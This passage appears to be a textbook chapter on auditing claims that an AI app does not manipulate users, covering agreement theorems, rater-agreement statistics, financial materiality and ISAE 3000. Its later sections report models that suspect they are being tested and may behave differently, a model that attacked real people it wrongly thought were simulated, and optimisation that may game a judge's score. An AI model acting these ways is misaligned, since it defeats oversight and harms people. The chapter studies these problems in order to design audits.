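The philosopher Donald Gillies gives a different reason to want a shared standard. In *Philosophical Theories of Probability* (2000), he argues that some probabilities are intersubjective, meaning that they belong to a group and not just to its members. His argument extends an older one about individuals. If someone is willing to bet at odds that break the rules of probability, an opponent can choose a set of bets that guarantees that person a loss. Gillies points out that an opponent can do the same to a group whose members bet at different odds, even if each member's odds follow the rules.

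Suppose two departments of the bus operator disagree about how likely tonight's notice is to cause more than ten complaints. The safety team gives this a probability of 0.20 and the commercial team 0.05, and each will buy or sell bets at its own odds. An outsider buys a ticket from the commercial team for £5 that pays £100 if there are more than ten complaints, and sells it to the safety team for £20. Any £100 payout passes from the commercial team to the safety team, so the operator loses £15 however many complaints there are.

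The departments can prevent this by agreeing on a probability, but the argument doesn't determine which one, since 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90 would all protect them equally well from the outsider. Gillies also restricts the argument to groups whose members have a common interest and can communicate. The departments share a bank account, so a loss to the operator matters to both of them. The operator and the nurse don't share an account, and if an outsider made money by betting with both of them, each could still think their own bet was fair.

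So by this argument, a developer's own staff have a reason to agree with each other, but the developer has no reason to agree with its auditor. The argument also suggests that auditors should have a common standard, because if they judge the same kind of notice differently, a developer can take each claim to whichever auditor is most lenient about it. Auditors don't lose money when this happens, but they share an interest in a common standard if they all want their certificates to mean something.

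### When honest people can't disagree

Robert Aumann proved his agreement theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their current credences in some event are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

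Suppose a developer and an auditor both start with a credence of 0.5 that a notice misleads most of its readers. Each privately runs an independent test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The developer's test finds no problem, so its credence falls to 0.2. The auditor's test finds one, so her credence rises to 0.8. When they honestly tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other's test found. The two results cancel out, so both return to 0.5.

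To prove the theorem, suppose it were common knowledge that the auditor's credence in an event is 0.8 and the developer's is 0.2. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. We can divide M into separate cases according to what the auditor might have learned. Her credence must be 0.8 in every case, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability of the event given M is an average over these cases, so it is also 0.8. If we divide M by what the developer might have learned, the same argument gives 0.2. But they have the same prior, which can give the event only one probability given M, so the two credences can't both be common knowledge.

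The developer and the auditor can agree in this way without having pooled what they know. Suppose the operator has shown each passenger one of two notices at random. The first misleads only new passengers, and the second misleads only regular ones. The developer knows which notice the nurse saw, and the auditor knows whether she is a regular passenger. If half of all passengers are regulars, the developer and the auditor each have a credence of 0.5 that the notice misled her. They learn nothing by telling each other this, however many times they do it, but they would know whether she was misled if they shared their evidence.

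With a real developer and auditor, the premise about common knowledge is usually the first to fail. The developer benefits if the auditor thinks the risk is low, so she can't assume that the figure it states is its real credence. If she ignores the figure, her credence stays at 0.8. The developer can often solve this problem by giving her the test results themselves.

The assumption of a common prior is harder to repair. Suppose the developer started with a credence of 0.1, perhaps because its earlier notices caused few complaints, and the auditor started with 0.5. If they share both test results, which cancel out, they go back to 0.1 and 0.5. They can then know each other's credences and still disagree. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them should give way. But the auditor can report that the disagreement comes from their priors and not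 from hidden evidence, so a regulator knows what it has to decide.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Two people who agree on a standard may still apply it differently. To test this, we could have two raters read the same 100 conversations with the bus app and flag the ones they consider manipulative, without seeing each other's answers.

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater doesn't | Total |
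|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First rater doesn't | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 transcripts, which sounds impressive. But if they had each flagged 10 transcripts at random, we would still expect them to agree on most of the rest. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a measure in 1960 that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

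This is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here, the probability that both would flag a transcript by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that neither would is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The table also shows directly that when one rater flags a transcript, the other flags it only half the time.

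Kappa is also imprecise with so few flagged transcripts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. Kappa depends on how common the flagged behaviour is. If each rater had flagged 50 transcripts and they had again agreed on 90, chance agreement would be only 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. So a lower kappa for a rare kind of manipulation may not mean that the raters were less careful.

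Kappa doesn't show why raters disagree either. Suppose the first rater flags 10 transcripts and the second flags those 10 and 10 more. They still agree on 90, and kappa is 0.62. These raters may have the same idea of manipulation and differ only in how much of it they will tolerate. If so, a clearer threshold could fix the disagreement. In the original example, each rater flagged five transcripts that the other didn't, so they probably disagree about what manipulation looks like.

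Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 transcripts, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters, even if some skip some transcripts, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. For instance, a disagreement between "none" and "severe" can count for more than one between "none" and "mild". Krippendorff recommends relying on ratings with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. These cut-offs are conventions, but the two raters fall well short of both.

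High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. If both follow an instruction to flag every message that mentions crime, kappa will be close to 1, but they will flag an ordinary safety warning about crime and miss a message that makes a passenger feel guilty without mentioning it. Low agreement does show that some ratings are wrong, if each transcript either is manipulative or isn't, because whenever two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. To find out whether raters who agree are right, we need evidence other than ratings, such as what passengers believed after they read the messages.

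### When one AI model does all the judging

Researchers now often use a language model as the rater, because it can read thousands of transcripts cheaply. It may also be very consistent, but a model's agreement with itself is little evidence that it is right. Suppose a model misjudges 10 per cent of transcripts, and always the same ones. The majority verdict from three runs will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Three judges who each misjudged 10 per cent of transcripts independently would produce a wrong majority only 2.8 per cent of the time. AgentDecept, a benchmark of deceptive reports by AI agents, takes three votes from a single model, so its voting may correct fewer errors than a vote among independent judges would.

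Abdulhai and colleagues reported how well their measures of deception correlated with human ratings, but a high correlation doesn't show that the ratings agree. If people rate four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect although the ratings differ on every conversation. That doesn't matter for ranking conversations from least to most deceptive, but it matters a lot if a regulator bans everything rated 4 or above. The researchers also gave their judges the true facts about each house or charity, which a verifier may not have.

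The judge can also be much less accurate on difficult cases. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to detect manipulative cues matched people's labels on only 57.3 per cent of a set of harder examples. If the model and the people had each found cues in half of them, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa about 0.15.

A more serious problem arises when developers train a system to satisfy the judge. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small model to sell houses with less deception, using their belief misalignment score as the reward. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard model of the same size. That is a large improvement, but the same measure supplied both the reward and the final score, and it relies on a language model's estimate of what the buyer believes. The trained model may have become more honest, or it may only have learned which phrases lower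 the score. The researchers could check by asking human buyers what they believe after talking to each model.

A second judge from another company helps less than we might hope, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. They didn't specifically test judgements about deception or manipulation, but there is no obvious reason those would be exempt.

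People therefore need to check a sample of the model's verdicts, including conversations it didn't flag. Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 conversations as manipulative. People recheck 100 of the flagged ones and reject 40. They also read 500 of the others and find 5 that the model missed. This suggests that about 120 of the 200 flags are right, and that the model missed about 98 manipulative conversations among the remaining 9,800. The estimated total is 218, close to the model's count of 200, but the model found only 55 per cent of those 218. A developer that reported just the overall rate would be nearly right about how often its app manipulates people, even though the model had misclassified many individual conversations.

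## How auditors check claims that depend on someone's decisions

Suppose a developer reports that its app manipulated people in 200 of 10,000 conversations, when the true figure is 218. Whether this error matters depends on what readers will do with the report. A regulator that investigates any app with more than 500 such conversations would do the same with either figure, but if its limit is 210, the error would lead it to miss an app it should investigate. Financial auditors call an error material if they could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. Materiality is therefore an agent-relative property that auditors routinely check.

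### The reasonable investor

US law defines materiality in terms of an imagined investor. In 1969, National Industries owned 34 per cent of TSC Industries and wanted to take over the rest. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending the deal. One shareholder, Northway, sued them, claiming the statement left out important facts, and an appeals court ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

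In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a test that treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Court worried that companies afraid of lawsuits would bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the fact would have changed a vote. The Court called materiality an objective question because it concerns a reasonable investor, so the opinion of Northway, the shareholder that sued, didn't settle it.

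Materiality also depends on what readers already know. The statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose that National owned 34 per cent of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors. A reasonable shareholder would therefore already have known that National had some influence. The Court refused to treat the chairmanship as so obviously important that reasonable people couldn't disagree.

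It can also depend on a baseline. The statement told shareholders that they would receive substantially more than the market price of their shares. It left out a bank's advice that the warrants were worth $3.50 each, when their market price was $5.25. Using the bank's figure, the appeals court calculated that holders of ordinary TSC shares would receive only 2 per cent more than the November market price, just before the companies sent the statement. The companies preferred prices from early October, when they had set the terms, which gave 14 per cent, because they argued that news of the deal had already pushed up TSC's shares by November. The Supreme Court left it to a trial to decide whether the difference was material.

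### Why five per cent isn't enough

Auditors often start with a rule of thumb that errors below 5 per cent of profit are probably immaterial. Suppose a company reports a profit of $20 million when its true profit was $19.6 million and analysts had forecast $19.8 million. The error is only 2 per cent of the reported profit, but it hides the company's failure to meet the forecast.

The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, list this as one of several reasons why a small error may be material. In the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), they also mention errors that turn a loss into a profit, increase managers' pay or conceal an illegal transaction. They accept 5 per cent as a first step, but they write that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". (The bulletin gives the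 staff's interpretation and isn't a formal rule.)

The staff also don't let companies cancel out one material error with another. A company that overstates its revenue misleads investors even if it overstates its costs by the same amount and so reports the correct profit. Abdulhai and colleagues' score for deception has no such rule, so a house seller could offset a lie about a garage with a trivial truth.

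The SEC published the bulletin because companies were increasingly using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings. With a fixed threshold, they knew how much they could misstate without being challenged. The SEC staff treat intent as evidence that an error is material, though they don't think intent itself makes it material. Managers who deliberately adjust a figure presumably believe investors will care about the result. A verifier could apply the same reasoning to the bus operator. If the operator relabels just enough complaints as general enquiries to stay under a limit, it presumably expects the regulator to care about the total.

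Statistical significance doesn't provide a fixed threshold either. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Supreme Court in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) rejected a drug company's argument that reports of harmful side effects were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The same reasoning would suit rare harms from AI systems, since a few credible reports of a serious harm could change a regulator's decision long before there is enough data for a significant result.

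But without a fixed threshold, two auditors may disagree. The bulletin mentions one study that found auditors' judgements of materiality were not uniform, and another that suggested many auditors use a rule of 5 to 10 per cent of net income. So even here, Sen's person-invariance holds only roughly. Financial auditors also have an easier job than someone auditing the bus app would, because most investors want to know roughly the same thing, what their shares are worth, and accounting rules define how to calculate profit. Passengers want different things from the same notice, and no comparable rules define how much it misled them.

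### The parts of an assurance engagement

Auditors also check claims that aren't about profits, such as the claim that a hospital's emergency department provides value for money. They call this work an assurance engagement, and many follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

An assurance engagement involves at least three parties. For the bus app, the operator would be the responsible party, the auditor would be the practitioner, and the regulator and passengers would be the intended users of the report. The operator measures the app against agreed criteria and publishes the result. The auditor then gathers evidence and concludes in writing whether the result is free from material misstatement. A misstatement is any difference between the published result and the one that the criteria would give if properly applied. So a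 result can't be misstated until someone has chosen criteria, just as a claim about impact is neither true nor false until someone fixes its parameters.

The auditor must also consider who will use the report. The IAASB lets auditors assume that users know the subject reasonably well, read the report with reasonable diligence, understand that measurements are uncertain and make reasonable decisions. Auditors consider what users need as a group, and normally ignore the needs of particular users unless the engagement was designed for them. An error about the last bus might therefore be immaterial in an audit for all the city's passengers, but it would be material in one for people who work nights.

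The standard distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor makes the risk of approving a false claim acceptably low and gives a positive opinion, for example that the operator has stated its figure correctly. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

Suppose the operator claims that a notice misleads at most 2 per cent of its readers, but it misleads 4 per cent. An auditor who tests 100 readers and accepts the claim if the notice misled no more than 2 of them has a 23 per cent chance of wrongly accepting it. With 1,000 readers and a cut-off of 20, the chance is less than 1 in 1,000. Under the standard, the auditor decides how low the risk should be. Materiality is the same at both levels, because users need the same information however much work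 the auditor does.

### Five marks of suitable criteria

Under ISAE 3000, auditors may accept an engagement only if the criteria have five characteristics. The table applies these characteristics to the claim "This assistant does not manipulate its users", which many developers would like to make.

| Characteristic | What suitable criteria do | Problem with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Help the intended users make decisions | A passenger can't tell whether it covers the taxi offer on her screen |
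| Completeness | Include everything that could reasonably affect those decisions | It gives no separate result for people who work nights |
| Reliability | Let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results | Auditors may disagree about whether a true report of a robbery is manipulative |
| Neutrality | Avoid bias | The operator can decide afterwards what counts as manipulation |
| Understandability | Make sense to the intended users | Some passengers will think it means only that the app doesn't lie |

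The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations, or judgements of one individual's experiences, aren't suitable criteria. An auditor therefore can't use the nurse's feeling that the app pressured her as the standard for manipulation. Audits of manipulation are still possible, because an auditor can count how many of 1,000 passengers give a particular answer to a particular question.

### Rewriting the claim until an auditor can check it

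The operator, the regulator and some passengers could rewrite the claim by fixing one parameter at a time, perhaps starting with the users. The app's messages about taxis matter most to passengers who have just lost their last bus, so the claim should cover those passengers. It should also name the app's version and settings. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that the same model can behave differently with different software around it, so test results apply to the whole configured system.

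The group then needs an effect that an auditor can count, such as taxi bookings that passengers later reject. Frightening messages would be simple to count, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the rate of manipulative cues is a poor predictor of whether people change their minds.

This requires choosing which of the passenger's judgements to use as the reference point, because her view of the booking may change when she sees the robbery report and again when she learns how the app chose it for her. If the group chooses her informed judgement, the auditor explains to her the day after the booking how the app chose what to show her, then asks whether she would still have booked.

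Some passengers would reject the booking anyway, perhaps because the taxi was expensive. The claim therefore needs a baseline. For a random half of the passengers, the app shows a plain list of ways to get home, with prices, and the auditor asks these passengers the same question the next day. Once the group adds a threshold and an expiry date, the claim reads:

> Compared with a plain list of options and prices, version 4.2 of the app leads at most 2 more in every 100 adults who have just lost their last bus to book a taxi that they reject once they know how the app chose what to show them. This statement expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the operator changes the model, its instructions or the rule for choosing messages.

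Suppose the auditor tests each version of the screen on 2,000 passengers. With the usual screen, 60 passengers book a taxi and later reject the booking, compared with 40 with the plain list. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.97 points, so the claim only just passes. In a similar example from the IAASB, the criteria allow an error rate of 10 per cent and the measured rate is 9 per cent. The IAASB suggests that the auditor may need to do more work in such a case.

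The average could also hide a serious problem for one group of passengers. If 200 of the 2,000 passengers work nights, all 20 of the extra rejected bookings could be theirs, which would be 10 in every 100. To satisfy the completeness requirement, the claim should probably include a separate limit for night workers, and the auditor would need to test more of them.

No calculation can show that 2 in 100 is the right threshold. According to ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users chose or helped choose the criteria. That is a good reason to involve passengers and the regulator before the test. If the group writes criteria specially for this audit, the report should warn readers that the result may not suit other purposes.

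The new claim covers much less than the original. It leaves out passengers who were frightened by the robbery report but walked home anyway. It also leaves out anyone whose values the app has changed so much that she approves of the booking even when she knows how the app works.

### Auditing the companies that build AI

The bus operator can let an auditor test its app on passengers, but the auditor may also need to examine the model behind the app. The company that built the model has many reasons to keep information private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a thorough test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

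An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's internal workings, and grey-box access includes some of them.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of the model, and some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
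| 2: Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews across the company | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: High | Several years | White-box access to all models, and to any relevant record or employee | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on hardware, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody is using a completely new method of evasion |

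Brundage and colleagues call the fourth level "treaty-grade" because it borrows from the verification of arms control agreements. The United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety, since each would have to assume that the other might cheat. Auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering and pay whistleblowers who reveal undisclosed computing.

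In January 2026, only the first level was achievable. Brundage and colleagues thought the fourth might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They very roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second, while the third and fourth could cost several million dollars a year.

ISAE 3000's two levels describe how much risk of error an auditor accepts, whereas these four levels also describe how much dishonesty an audit could detect. But even an audit at the highest level might reveal little about whether an app manipulates its users. Brundage and colleagues list access to a company's models, records, employees and computers. An auditor can't use these to find out whether the nurse would still have booked the taxi if she had known how the app works, and has to ask passengers instead.

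Recent assessments by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, resemble the first level. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to it for ten working days and could read its reasoning. METR ran a few tests of how well the model could do AI research, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment. It could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors, as long as they can't unduly influence the conclusions. METR disclosed that Anthropic could make changes, but not whether any changes affected the conclusions.

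An auditor who hopes to work for the same company again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for this audit doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into how to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

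Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), it can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't need the provider's business, so it has less reason to be lenient than a private auditor. But an evaluation of the model that the bus app uses wouldn't settle whether the app manipulates passengers, because that also depends on the operator's instructions and its rule for choosing messages.

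### When a certificate should expire

An accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within weeks. METR (2026) published its summary about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it dated from 23 September. METR referred readers to a broader assessment that it had already published, which was based on much more internal information.

Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to specify the conditions under which it holds, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how people get access to it. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed it. They also recommend checking more often the things that change faster. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, look at each new model at release, and monitor its everyday behaviour continuously.

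Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on which changes to an AI system are material. As a starting point, the financial definition suggests that a change is material if we could reasonably expect it to alter a decision that someone makes by relying on the certificate. By this test, a new rule for choosing messages in the bus app is probably material, even if it changes only one line of code. A new typeface probably isn't, though it may affect every screen.

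### When a model suspects a test

An auditor can't rely on a test if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

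Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test conversations with a model like this and finds no manipulation. Taken at face value, this result gives 95 per cent confidence that the model manipulates people in less than 0.3 per cent of similar conversations. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves at other times. Then only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit for such conversations is about 7 per cent.

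A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or may believe it and behave no differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance". In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored the result. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how much to discount the good results. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company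 believes.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that these people were part of a simulation. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks nothing is real.

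An auditor should look for evidence of good behaviour in real use as well as in tests, because an agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. Financial auditors have a similar problem, since companies know that an audit is coming. They examine records from before the audit, and ISAE 3000 warns them that discussing detailed plans with the company can make their checks too predictable. The taxi experiment also helps here because it involves real passengers who have really lost their bus. The app may still suspect a test, but it should have no more reason to than on any other night.

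### Michael Power's criticism of auditing

The accounting scholar Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often change what they are supposed to check. An organisation has to create records, targets and procedures before its work can be audited, and auditors then tend to check these instead of the work itself. Power describes two ways this can go wrong. One department may produce excellent paperwork while everyone else carries on as before, or people may reshape their work to suit whatever auditors measure.

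Both could happen with the bus app. The operator could keep a perfect record of its official rules for choosing messages while the model pressures passengers in ways those rules don't mention. Or the operator could stop showing crime reports to keep down the number of rejected bookings. A passenger might then walk, without a warning, down a street where someone was robbed an hour earlier. The operator could also keep frightening people, but to sell monthly passes, which the audit doesn't count.

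Power's criticism shows that the rewritten claim isn't a substitute for the original. Still, the narrower claim gives useful information to people who have just lost their last bus, while the original gave passengers very little to rely on. The operator could, however, mislead people by advertising the certificate as proof that its app never manipulates anyone. ISAE 3000 partly addresses this risk. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, an auditor can check that aspect alone, but may need to make clear that the report doesn't cover the whole subject.

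Auditors can also reduce the distortion by measuring outcomes instead of paperwork. The taxi experiment relies on what passengers think of their own bookings, and the operator can't improve that result just by writing a better policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and to protect them against gaming, instead of only confirming results on the company's measures. ISAE 3000 requires the criteria to be available to the intended users, but an auditor can publish what counts as a failure without revealing which weeks or passengers the next audit will sample.

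The history of the 5 per cent rule partly supports Power. Auditors used the threshold, and companies learned to keep their adjustments below it. The SEC's staff responded by treating the threshold as only a first step and requiring auditors to consider everything else that might matter to investors. *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (Thomson Reuters, 2024) reports that experts told an SEC advisory committee in 2024 that this guidance didn't need to change, although one of those experts had designed it. A verifier of AI systems faces the same trade-off. A fixed threshold is easier for a second auditor to check than a judgement about all the circumstances, but it is also easier for a company to game.

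An auditor can at least watch for signs that a measure no longer tracks what it is supposed to represent. Every three months, the auditor could interview 50 randomly chosen passengers about the app without a fixed list of questions. If the number of rejected bookings keeps falling while more passengers say the app frightens or pressures them, the auditor should look for a better measure. The passengers' descriptions may be too vague to serve as criteria, but they can show that the existing criteria have missed something.
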